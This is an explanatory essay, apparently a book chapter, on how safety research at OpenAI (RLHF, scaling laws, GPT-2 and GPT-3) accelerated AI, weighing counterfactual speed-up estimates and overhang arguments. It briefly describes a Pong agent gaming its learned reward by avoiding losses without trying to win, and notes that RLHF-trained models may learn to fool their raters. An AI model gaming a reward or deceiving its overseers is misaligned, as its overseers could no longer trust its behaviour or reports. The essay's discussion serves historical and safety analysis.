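Well before they founded Anthropic, Amodei and several colleagues believed that safety research needed very capable models. They acted on that belief at OpenAI, where two lines of work that began for safety reasons were later used to build ChatGPT: a method for training AI systems on people's judgements, and formulas that predict how much a language model improves with more data and computing power. *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of Hao's book on OpenAI, includes code generation as a third. Hao writes that many of the people who feared AI most came to feel that Altman was turning their work against its purpose.

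Some overlap between safety research and capabilities research is hard to avoid. An AI system that ignores what its user wants is both a safety problem and a poor product, so fixing the safety problem often improves the product.

### Learning from human preferences

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more. This suits games, which come with a score. But nobody knows how to write down a score for cleaning a table, and if a programmer writes a rough one, the agent may find a way to score highly without cleaning the table. Bostrom and others feared that a superintelligence might fail in the same way, with far worse results.

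Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, let people supply the score by comparing examples. The six authors came from OpenAI and DeepMind, and included Amodei, Legg and Tom Brown, a future co-founder of Anthropic. Their method has four parts, which run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in a game or a simulated world.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
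3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score.
4. The agent trains on the reward model's scores in place of a real reward.

The third step turns choices into numbers. Let *d* be the reward model's score for clip A minus its score for clip B. The predicted probability that a person will prefer A is then

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)).

This is called a logistic function. If the two scores are equal, the prediction is 50%. A one-point lead for A raises it to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

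The researchers fitted the model using a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model had assigned to the person's actual choice. If the model gave A a 73% probability, the penalty is 0.31 when the person picks A and 1.31 when the person picks B. Training adjusts the network to minimize the total penalty. After enough comparisons, the model can score clips that nobody has watched, so people had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did.

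In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it from 900 comparisons, which the researchers supplied in less than an hour without having to describe a backflip in code. On eight standard robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward.

Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agents learned a good deal in most of the seven games, but the one playing Qbert never got past the first level. In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on human feedback did better than those trained on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car.

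The experiments also produced a small version of the failure that worried safety researchers. When the team collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

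"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" presents its method as a step towards telling AI systems what people really want, and as a way to extend reinforcement learning to many more tasks. The method was also cheap, with an Atari run costing about $25 in computing and about $36 in labour at the American minimum wage. The low cost mattered for safety because most researchers Christiano had spoken to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. A company would also want to know the cost before using the method in a product.

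### From backflips to chatbots

Christiano wanted to apply the method to language from the start. His first attempt, in 2017, used an older kind of language network and did not look promising enough to continue. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher at OpenAI, then built a larger team, which got the method to work on language models in 2019. By then people were calling it reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some of the team later adapted RLHF for OpenAI's products.

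InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. The original GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, which is a different task. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to help with the tuning. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers to about 13,000 prompts, many of which the contractors had written. The contractors also ranked rival answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to fit a reward model. The team then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

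The contractors preferred answers from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and their count is a rough measure of its size. The contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model the same size as GPT-3 85% of the time. On tasks where answers had to use only information from a given text, the tuned models' answers contained made-up information in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. The tuned models also produced about a quarter fewer toxic responses than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but they were no less biased.

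The contractors judged how good the answers looked, on requests typical of OpenAI's customers. The small model did not know more than one 135 times its size, but customers pay for good answers, and by that standard tuning the model helped more than making it a hundred times larger.

Safety researchers had worried about an "alignment tax", meaning performance that a developer gives up to make a model behave well. Ouyang and colleagues found a small one. Scores fell on several public language tests, but the team recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text back in. For OpenAI's customers, the method made the models more useful overall, which is why it spread so easily.

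The gain for safety was real but narrower. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they had fitted GPT-3 to the preferences of a particular group of contractors and researchers. A model trained this way learns to produce answers that people rate highly, which is different from learning to pursue what those people want. The difference would matter most in a system able to fool its raters.

### Scaling laws

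RLHF made better use of what a model could already do. The second line of work was about how to make the model itself better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and recorded the loss of each, which measures how badly it predicts text. The loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the next word, or piece of a word, that actually came. When they spent computing power in the best way, the loss followed a simple formula:

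*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05,

where *C* is the amount of computing power and *C*₀ is a constant.

Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. Suppose a model has a loss of 3, which means it typically gives the right word a probability of about 5%. After the tenfold increase, its loss is 2.67 and the typical probability is about 7%. A hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 21%. To halve the loss, a lab would need 2^20, or about a million, times the computing power.

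These returns look poor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of the theory of deep learning, points out that such a small exponent makes it important to divide the budget well. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that with ten times the computing power, a lab should make its model about 5.4 times larger and give it only about 1.9 times as much text. Extra text also uses up computing power, and larger models learn more from each piece of text, so model size should grow faster even though, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the loss falls faster with more text than with more parameters. The advice to labs was therefore to build very large models.

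The formula was valuable because it was regular. The trend held as computing power grew more than ten-million-fold, and it showed no sign of flattening at the upper end, although Kaplan and colleagues said that it must eventually. Before this, a lab that wanted ten times as much money had to ask its funders to trust a hunch. With the formula, it could train some small models cheaply, extend the line, and predict how well a large one would do before anybody paid for it.

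Investors care about that kind of assurance. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that uncertain returns are part of what stops them from putting everything into computing power at once. The second phase of one cluster built by Musk's xAI needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, and a thousandfold increase would probably cost at least a thousand times more, so overestimating the returns would be very expensive. Scaling laws reduced the uncertainty about whether a bigger model would be better at predicting text. But they don't predict revenue, and *From Approximation to Emergence* treats them as fits to a limited range of data that may not hold outside that range.

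Four of Anthropic's seven founders worked on the paper. Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led it, Brown helped develop the software, and Amodei gave guidance throughout. In a recorded conversation among Anthropic's founders, Chris Olah recalls that the scaling work took place within the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI. The team thought good forecasts would make people take both the team and safety seriously.

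That was a sensible motive, since few people will prepare for something they think is a hundred years away. But a forecast that performance will rise with spending also gives people a reason to spend more. The team published its forecast, which made it available to every competitor and investor and helped bring about the predicted progress.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Amodei gives another motive in the same conversation. He says that RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because existing models weren't smart enough for it.

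Hao's reporting supports him. After the backflip, Amodei wanted to try human feedback beyond toy problems. Alec Radford, a researcher at OpenAI, had built a language model called GPT-1, but it was too limited. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough to hold a meaningful conversation about human values. Radford collected a larger and more varied set of text, while Amodei and other safety researchers trained bigger and bigger models on it. The largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, became GPT-2.

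GPT-2 wrote well enough that OpenAI tested whether it could write fake news articles, and held back the full version for about nine months for fear of misuse. Amodei agreed that larger models could be more dangerous. But according to Hao, he concluded that OpenAI should build them as fast as possible and delay their release, so that a careful lab would have a lead and could use the time to make its models safe.

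Amodei wanted to train the next model on all ten thousand chips of a supercomputer that Microsoft was about to deliver. At the time, researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Many colleagues doubted that it would work, and some argued for growing in smaller steps, which they thought more scientific and predictable. Sutskever, Brockman and Altman backed Amodei, and the result was GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2.

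Amodei's plan required OpenAI to keep GPT-3 private and stay ahead of its rivals. But safety researchers had controlled what OpenAI trained, not what it sold, and the company began selling access to the model in June 2020, which Hao says Amodei had not intended. His own team also published a paper that year describing how they had built it.

Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022) that GPT-3 and its commercial release had drawn much more attention to large language models and created "somewhat of a competitive spirit". He did not think OpenAI had predicted this, though he said it could have, with difficulty. Hilton was fairly sympathetic to the company at the time, but in March 2026 he added a note saying that he no longer held many of the post's opinions and warning that OpenAI and its leaders tended to make misleading statements.

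Someone else might have built GPT-3 soon anyway, since its ingredients did not come from the safety movement. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the type of network that all these models use, and Radford's work on GPT-1 had nothing to do with safety. But Hao found no other company willing to spend so much on scaling before ChatGPT showed that the spending was worthwhile. Even after GPT-3, Google's leaders did not adopt a proposal by Jeff Dean, their head of AI research, to pool the company's computing power for one giant model. DeepMind did move more resources to language models after GPT-3, partly because Irving, who had left OpenAI's safety group to work there, urged it to.

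The safety researchers probably caused large language models to arrive sooner. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that his group believed more firmly than most people at OpenAI that models would keep improving, almost without end, as developers added computing power, and that scaling alone would not be enough. The first belief gave them a reason to scale models quickly, and the second led them to think they should be the ones to do it.

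RLHF worked on GPT-3, and safety researchers could study the faults of a real language model, as they had wanted. But the more ambitious methods Christiano hoped to build on RLHF needed still larger models, so this reasoning will always give safety researchers a use for the next one. One of these methods was debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer that is too hard to check alone. Christiano had expected such methods to start producing interesting results on a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and later said he had been wrong by a factor of about a hundred.

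### Christiano and his critics

By one estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. It had been tuned with RLHF, so people in AI safety began to ask whether the method had done more harm than good. Christiano, RLHF's main inventor, defended the work in an early 2023 LessWrong post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

He argued that a field makes progress by solving one real problem at a time. Few engineers will listen to a warning that RLHF might fail subtly if nobody has tried it. Many of the more advanced proposals, including debate, use the same techniques, because they also train an AI on judgements that are expensive to collect. As for harm, he thought RLHF was not yet very important to companies' profits. Developers could get nearly the same result by training a model to imitate good answers, and somebody would have developed RLHF anyway once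 it became valuable.

Habryka replied in the comments that this was hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which had been available for a long time without attracting as much attention. Only Anthropic had built a similar training system, largely with the same people. He also remembered safety researchers telling him that the work was valuable because it might not happen without them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies would inevitably have done it.

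Much of their dispute depends on how well imitation would have worked. In 2022 OpenAI released two similar models, one trained to imitate the answers people had rated highest and one trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the RLHF model was only modestly better. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because its chat window was free and simple, and because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

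Habryka found support for his view in February 2023, when Microsoft launched a chatbot known as Sydney that soon began behaving aggressively towards users. Microsoft seemed to have trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that RLHF was what made such a product sellable. But the claim about Microsoft's methods was an outsider's guess, and another commenter thought the company had done the training badly.

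Ouyang and colleagues provide better evidence than either anecdote. In 73% of comparisons, people preferred InstructGPT to a version of GPT-3 that had only learned to imitate the contractors' answers. That is a large margin, although training the model to imitate only the highest-rated answers would have narrowed it, so RLHF was probably worth more to OpenAI than Christiano allowed.

His claim that others would have developed it is more convincing. The 2017 paper cites research on learning from human ratings and rankings going back to 2011, and describes its approach as basically the same as that of two earlier papers. Its contribution was to make the idea work on modern neural networks. Any company that wanted to sell a chatbot would have had a strong reason to try that.

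He also argued that safety researchers are too small a share of the field to account for much of its progress. By Hilton's rough count, OpenAI in 2022 had about 30 researchers working on alignment and 100 on capabilities. But a headcount understates the influence of people like Amodei, who led research when OpenAI trained GPT-3.

Another commenter argued that Christiano's work made no difference if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by making AI more capable if they would not have. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner, and that one has to weigh the harm against the benefit. He was right, but companies also got RLHF sooner. The head start probably helped researchers more until 2022, since no popular product used the method, but after ChatGPT it helped companies at least as much.

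The two men did not differ greatly on the size of the effect. Christiano guessed that his years at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days, and Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had brought it forward by two to four months. Christiano thought critics had a better case against safety researchers for helping to train large language models in the first place.

### The hardware overhang

Many people at OpenAI had an argument that this acceleration was beneficial. Computer chips improve every year, whether or not AI does. If AI software falls behind, unused computing power builds up (an "overhang"), and when somebody uses it, AI may improve too suddenly for people to adapt. On this view, it is safer to advance AI early, while hardware still limits its capabilities. In February 2023 Altman cited the risk of such an overhang as a reason to prefer that powerful AI arrive soon and develop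 gradually.

The meaning of "overhang" has shifted. A commenter on *Taboo compute overhang*, another LessWrong post, recalls that Bostrom used "hardware overhang" when discussing how suddenly superintelligence might arrive. The commenter proposes that an overhang exists if developers could quickly make their largest training runs much larger, a definition that fits most of the recent debate.

A reader of *Against “argument from overhang risk”* gives the example of a three-year pause in AI development during which three new generations of chips appear, each four times as good as the last. A billion dollars would then buy 64 times as much computing power. By Kaplan's formula, that would lower a model's loss by 19% in one step. Without the pause, the loss might have fallen by about 7% with each generation.

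*Steelmanning OpenAI's short timelines slow takeoff goal* gives another reason not to mind the lost time. Ten years before ChatGPT, hardly anybody expected powerful AI to be a language model. If most useful safety research has to wait until people can see what kind of AI they are dealing with, extra years at the beginning help little, while a sudden jump at the end takes away much of the time when that research could be done.

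The argument depends on how much ground developers could make up after a delay. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers a limit on training runs and finds that it leads to a jump only if two conditions hold. The limit has to end suddenly, and labs have to be able to catch up with where they would have been. Let *T* be the length of a pause and *f* the fraction of the lost ground that labs recover at once when it ends. The pause then delays dangerous AI by

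(1 − *f*) × *T*.

If *f* is 0, the pause gains the whole of *T* and there is no jump. If *f* is 1, it gains no time and the world gets a sudden jump. For any *f* above 0, a pause gains less time than it seems to, but a five-year pause with *f* at 0.6 would still gain two years. To show that a pause does harm, one must show that *f* is close to 1 or that the jump is dangerous enough to outweigh the time gained.

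AI Impacts thinks *f* lies somewhere in between but does not know where. There are good reasons to doubt that it is close to 1. Labs learn from each training run how to do the next one, so a developer that skipped several sizes would probably waste part of its computing power. A lab coming out of a pause would also have missed the revenue, investors and talented staff that each generation of models brings in, and the help those models give researchers in building the next generation.

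Chip development also depends on AI. Manufacturers build AI chips because AI companies buy them, so faster AI progress leads to more and better hardware, and the overhang that early scaling was supposed to use up grows again. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It*, replies to Altman by pointing out that he later sought a dramatic expansion of computing hardware himself. This suggests that he wasn't relying on the overhang argument, though it doesn't refute it.

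There is little historical evidence. Jeffrey Heninger looked for comparable cases in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* (2023) and summarized his answer as "No." A reader of AI Impacts objected that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, whereas AI may depend mainly on computing power, which gets cheaper even if AI labs stop work. That objection was stronger in 2019, when video games and cryptocurrency paid for much of the progress in graphics chips, than it is now, when AI pays for much of it.

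GPT-3 is the best example of an overhang. The chips already existed, but nobody had thought of using ten thousand of them to train one language model. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, written in 2020 soon after GPT-3 appeared, considers whether spending could grow another thousandfold. It notes that a government could in principle afford this, since the Apollo programme took a share of the American economy that would now be worth about $1 trillion. Amodei's team responded to the overhang with a very large jump. If sudden jumps are the danger, the colleagues who wanted to grow in smaller steps had the better plan, as long as no other lab made the jump first.

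In 2022, Christiano, who had often heard the argument at OpenAI, said he thought the effect had been real. He guessed that it outweighed all the extra research that the safety field of five years earlier could have done with more time. But he thought faster progress had other downsides that were larger still, including fewer years for the field to grow. He concluded that the case for speeding up had been wrong, and that it had caught on at OpenAI at least partly because people there wanted to believe it.

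## How much did the alliances speed up AI?

Christiano guessed that his own years at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. In a LessWrong discussion in the spring of 2023, a reader who was "very angry about what happened" estimated that the rationalist community had brought it forward by around five years. Another was surprised that the figure was so low, having assumed that people meant ten to forty years. These estimates differ partly because Christiano was judging one person's work and the others a whole movement. But even among people who consider the same labs over the same years, estimates range from months to several years.

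Nobody can rerun the 2010s without the safety movement. One can, however, split the estimate into parts and look for evidence on each.

### Three numbers

Take a single lab. Let *p* be the probability that nobody would have founded or funded it without the safety network. Let *t* be the number of years before somebody else did the same work, and *s* the share of the whole field's progress that ran through the lab. The expected speed-up is then

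*p* × *t* × *s*.

The last two numbers multiply because a field that loses a share *s* of its progress moves at 1 − *s* of its old speed. If a lab accounts for 30% of progress and nothing replaces it for two years, the field falls 0.6 years behind. Multiplying by *p* allows for the chance that the lab would have existed without the network.

Here are two illustrative cases. The inputs are invented, though a reasonable person could defend any of them.

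| | Small effect | Large effect |
|---|---|---|
| *p*: chance that the lab needed the network | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| *t*: years until someone else filled the gap | 2 | 3 |
| *s*: share of the field's progress | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Speed-up | 0.3 years (about four months) | 2.16 years (about two years) |

The second result is seven times the first, although each input differs by less than a factor of three. Starting from the small case, raising only *t* to its higher value gives 5.4 months, raising only *p* gives 6.5, and raising only *s* gives 9.6. The share of progress accounts for about as much of the disagreement as the other two inputs together, even though most arguments on the subject are about whether somebody else would have built the same thing.

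Anyone who estimates that the speed-up was five years or more must also believe that the gap would have lasted at least that long, because *p* and *s* cannot exceed 1.

The formula assumes that a delayed field makes up none of the lost time. If labs could have used cheaper chips to make up half of it immediately, both results would halve. A commenter in the 2023 discussion granted that the safety movement might have given AGI research a ten-year head start, but expected a world without the movement to reach AGI less than four years after ours, because its researchers would start with much better hardware.

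The total speed-up can't be found by estimating each lab's contribution separately and adding them up, because the labs' origins are linked. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI because Google owned DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Without DeepMind, the other two labs would probably not have existed or would have been different.

### Would the labs have existed anyway?

Most of these labs would probably have found other backers without the network's money, though later. But it is hard to imagine two of the three existing without the network's ideas and people.

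Anthropic shows the difference most clearly. In a 2025 reply to Ellen's essay, Tallinn argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and that in most alternative histories venture capitalists would have backed Anthropic from the start. He said the founders chose safety-minded investors because they did not want the profit motive to shape their early strategy, though he allowed that such investors might have helped with recruiting. Tallinn has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the largest sums that venture capitalists have given to other former OpenAI researchers came after ChatGPT. Even so, *p* for Anthropic looks well below one half if we consider only the money. But the founders came out of the safety movement and started the company for its reasons, so *p* would be close to 1 if we compared the outcome with a world where the movement had never existed.

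In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the goal seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might some day deserve a Nobel Peace Prize for it. Altman was teasing a critic, so his wording should not be taken too literally, and his 2015 emails to Musk argue from fear of Google without mentioning Yudkowsky. But Altman and Musk had both read Bostrom, whose book grew out of Yudkowsky's circle, and without that fear they had little reason to start a nonprofit rival to Google.

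DeepMind's founders needed the network mainly for their first investment, and could probably have raised money by 2013 without it. By then AlexNet, the image-recognition model that Hinton and his two students built in Toronto, had changed the field. It owed nothing to the safety movement, and *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) notes that the original paper listed no company among its authors' affiliations. Sutskever, one of the students, would have worked on neural networks even if nobody had written about superintelligence, as would Hinton, Hassabis and most of the other scientists who shaped the field.

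The total OpenAI raised as a charity was about an eighth of Microsoft's first investment, and safety-minded investors supplied about 0.5% of what Anthropic had raised by October 2026. People who think the effect was small often cite these proportions, but they are weak evidence about *p*, because a company has to raise its first million before it can raise billions, and few people will fund it at that stage.

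The alliances may have sped up AI more through people than through money. One commenter on a forum for effective altruists defended Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI as a cheap way to gain influence. The commenter thought that OpenAI staff with effective altruist motives had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, and that the money had contributed very little by comparison.

### How long would the gap have lasted?

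Founders of AI labs have usually justified their work by saying that somebody else would build the technology anyway. Nearly everyone agrees that somebody would have done so eventually, but the speed-up depends on how soon, which is an empirical question. Even if Altman was right that nobody could stop AI forever, it could still have taken somebody else twenty years longer to build it.

Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, attacked the assumption in a December 2022 essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She listed valuable technologies that people have slowed or left alone, including human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear power, and complained that people who were worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down without thinking the idea through. Her examples refute the view that anything profitable gets built as fast as possible. But regulators or strong public feeling held back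 most of these technologies, and neither was holding back AI in 2015. If AI had developed slowly without OpenAI, it would have been because companies did not see the point of spending more.

Hao's reporting suggests that leaders at other companies, like those at Google, held back after GPT-3. Researchers at Meta asked for more resources to pursue language models, but their leaders were not interested, so the researchers used what computing power they could find. A Chinese AI researcher told Hao that no team in China, however good, would have received $1 billion to develop something without a clear account of what it would look like and what it was for. Chinese companies and investors began to fund huge models eagerly only after ChatGPT showed that customers would pay. Ellen, drawing on this reporting, guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few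 years.

The companies' reluctance had limits, though. By January 2020, Google had trained Meena, a chatbot it did not release. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) reports that Meena took more than a third as much computing power as GPT-3, which OpenAI described four months later. By May 2022, DeepMind, Google, Nvidia with Microsoft, and companies in China, South Korea and Israel had produced nine models roughly comparable to GPT-3 or better. Google's PaLM used about eight times as much computing power as GPT-3. These projects each cost millions or tens of millions of dollars, and the companies did not spend billions until after ChatGPT.

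Cottier tried to measure how far GPT-3 was ahead of its time by combining three estimates. The average trend in computing power pointed to a model of that size in June 2022, 25 months after the real one. Ambitious projects often run well ahead of the average, and allowing for that gave July 2020, a delay of only two months. The third estimate came from a researcher at a safety-focused lab, who thought GPT-3 had pushed other labs towards large language models about a year early. Cottier gave these weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

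0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months.

His 90% confidence interval runs from 5 to 17 months. The methods behind the average give widely different estimates, and the answer depends heavily on whether one compares OpenAI with a typical lab or with the boldest ones.

DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had kept its papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws private, another group would have made one of the two discoveries within about six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. He also thinks that GPT-3 sped up the work of Google and DeepMind by six months. Both companies already had the engineers, data and computers, but they had not realized how useful such models were or that larger ones would be predictably better.

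Some of DeepMind's progress would have come without GPT-3. Irving told Cottier that colleagues had begun to scale up language models soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, though GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". But Irving brought his belief in scaling with him from OpenAI's safety group, so his account does not show what DeepMind would have done if OpenAI had never existed.

All of Cottier's figures understate OpenAI's effect, because they measure how soon others would have matched GPT-3 in a world that already had GPT-2 and several years of OpenAI's published work. Without OpenAI from 2015 onward, the delay would have been longer. Ellen's guess overstates the effect, because he underrates how close others were to a popular chatbot. Google announced LaMDA, the successor to its Meena chatbot, in 2021 but kept it from the public. Two of the engineers behind these chatbots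 left in frustration and founded Character.AI, which opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT.

Cheaper computing power would also have closed the gap eventually. Cottier estimates that the final training run for GPT-3 cost about $12 million and that the run for Meta's replica two years later cost $1.7 million. Much of the saving came from newer chips, which were up to six times as efficient. By 2022, many research departments could afford a project that had needed the chief executive's approval in 2020. One participant in the 2023 LessWrong discussion used this argument against the largest estimates of the speed-up, saying that unless hardware stopped improving, somebody would have tried the same things within a decade.

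Overall, the evidence suggests that the alliances sped up large language models by a year or two. Three years is possible if the rest of the industry pursued these models because of GPT-2, but ten is very hard to defend.

The inevitability argument has become stronger since 2015, partly because people acted on it. It is now about China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", although the same essay calls for slower progress. He later said, in a passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If an American lab stopped today, a Chinese lab would soon reach the same point. In 2015 no Chinese lab was close behind, and if Hao's source is right, Chinese investors decided to fund the effort to catch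 up because of an American product.

### Whose progress was it?

The share of progress is the hardest input to settle, because several companies contributed things that were worth much more in combination.

The safety network's part in speeding up AI was modest if judged by inventions. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen listed the techniques behind the ten largest publicly documented language models of mid-2023 and recorded who had introduced each. Developers had adopted OpenAI's innovations about a third as often as Google's, even with DeepMind's left out of Google's total. The two OpenAI innovations that Cottier and colleagues single out are prompting a model with a few examples, from the GPT-3 paper, and training it to follow instructions, as in InstructGPT. Both came from the safety researchers' work described above, so the network accounts for a larger share of OpenAI's contribution than of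 its staff.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace which methods had made AI training more efficient. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms reduced the computing power needed to reach the same performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team tested individual techniques on small models, extrapolated to larger ones, and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. Most of it came from two changes. Replacing an older type of network with the Transformer, which Google introduced in 2017, raised efficiency 352-fold, and dividing computing power better between model size and the amount of training text raised it another 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the 3,360-fold gain and the better division for 16%.

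DeepMind made the second change in 2022, when it corrected the advice of Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI to spend extra computing power mostly on larger models. DeepMind found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. Any lab that followed Kaplan's advice in the meantime wasted some of its budget, so the safety researchers' formula may have slowed progress slightly even as it encouraged spending. Gundlach and colleagues caution that nobody knows which formula many developers used.

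However, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that between 60% and 95% of the improvement from 2012 to 2023 came from using more computing power rather than better methods. Any credit or blame OpenAI deserves for speeding up AI therefore depends mainly on its spending.

OpenAI played a much larger part in scaling up training runs. Google's biggest runs grew about ten-million-fold in 11 years, or a little over fourfold a year. OpenAI's grew a millionfold in six years, or tenfold a year, and by 2023 it held the record for the largest run with GPT-4. Part of that growth was catching up. Meta, which had no founders from the safety movement, grew its runs just as fast over a similar period but never held the record.

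OpenAI's safety researchers also helped secure Microsoft's investment. Bill Gates, who still had influence at Microsoft, had doubts about investing in OpenAI in 2019. According to Hao, neither its game-playing system nor its robotic hand impressed him. He wanted an AI that could read books, grasp scientific ideas and answer questions. That April, a small group of researchers flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged version of GPT-2, which Amodei's team had helped to build. The demonstration persuaded Gates just enough for the deal to go ahead, and OpenAI later trained GPT-3 on Microsoft's supercomputer.

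Google's credit for the Transformer can't be separated from OpenAI's credit for the spending, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the older type of network grows with scale. In their experiments, the Transformer needed about an eighth of the computing power to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. OpenAI's heavy spending therefore increased the effect of Google's invention, which in turn made the spending more productive. As a result, the shares of progress that would have disappeared without each company can add up to well over 100%. Someone who counts only OpenAI's own ideas might reasonably put *s* at 0.3, while someone who counts everything that depended on its willingness to spend could arrive at 0.8.

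For OpenAI between 2019 and 2022, 0.5 seems a fair middle value, and 0.8 seems reasonable for *p*. The speed-up is then about ten weeks with Cottier's gap of six months, and about 14 months with a gap of three years. A gap of a year and a half fits the evidence best and gives a speed-up of about seven months. All of these estimates would be smaller if later labs could have caught up quickly.

Speeding up products is also different from speeding up dangerous AI. One LessWrong commenter objected to the assumption that if a product comes out some months early, transformative AI will arrive correspondingly early. The objection is strongest for a chatbot's release date. It is weaker for the years after ChatGPT, because the influx of money in those years paid for larger computers, more researchers and better chips, which all help later systems arrive sooner.

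### What the participants think now

Nobody who took part in these events is a neutral judge of them, but they do not all defend themselves.

In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, Tallinn said in April 2023 that he had invested in AI companies to "displace money that doesn't care". He had tried to steer the technology by investing more than $100 million in over 100 start-ups, but said that "Plan A failed." From the start, he was glad that Anthropic focused on safety but aware that another lab meant "proliferation". He still thought Anthropic much more careful than its rivals, but he doubted that anyone should be doing such dangerous work and wanted governments to cap the computing power that developers may use to train a model.

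By 2025 Tallinn was less ready to say that he had made a mistake. He had discussed the Anthropic investment with Yudkowsky and Soares at the time, and had hesitated because investing might seem to endorse the company. Wei Dai, a computer scientist whose writing influenced the early rationalists, had declined to invest partly for that reason. But Tallinn did not think the world would obviously have been better if he had declined too. His usual defence is that the founders could have raised the money elsewhere. If so, he did little to speed AI up, but he also did little to displace money from careless investors, since the founders would have welcomed them just as readily.

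In early 2023 Karnofsky defended the OpenAI grant, and Christiano defended his work on RLHF. Yudkowsky, by contrast, has written that nothing else Musk has done could make up for the damage that launching OpenAI did to humanity's chances of survival. In his view, people working on AGI had begun to cooperate, and the launch turned their work into a fight over who would own the result. His criticism of Musk is awkward because he also helped start DeepMind, the first of these companies, by introducing Hassabis to Thiel.

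In March 2023, as his team closed a Berkeley office it had run for people working on AI risk, Habryka wrote that the safety, rationalist and effective altruist communities had played a substantial part in founding all three leading labs. He said he would feel better about a world without those labs, though he was quite unsure. He thought there was about a 3% chance that people close to the rationalists had sped up AI by more than a decade.

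Others thought that even a large speed-up might have been worth it. One participant in that discussion would not have given up LessWrong's whole history, including its work explaining why AI might be dangerous, for five extra years. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* develops this idea by imagining a history in which Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman. Ordinary companies build AI a few years later, as routine engineering. Then somebody rediscovers scaling laws, and progress accelerates sharply in an industry with almost no safety habits. The scenario is plausible but invented, and its outcome depends on the assumption that nobody else would have started to worry in the extra years, even though Good and Vinge had published their warnings long before any of these labs existed.

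### What one lab can change today

For the present, the AI Futures Project has a more formal estimate, which puts the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay at two or three days, or about 6% of the delay's length. This is the median of its model's results, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low.

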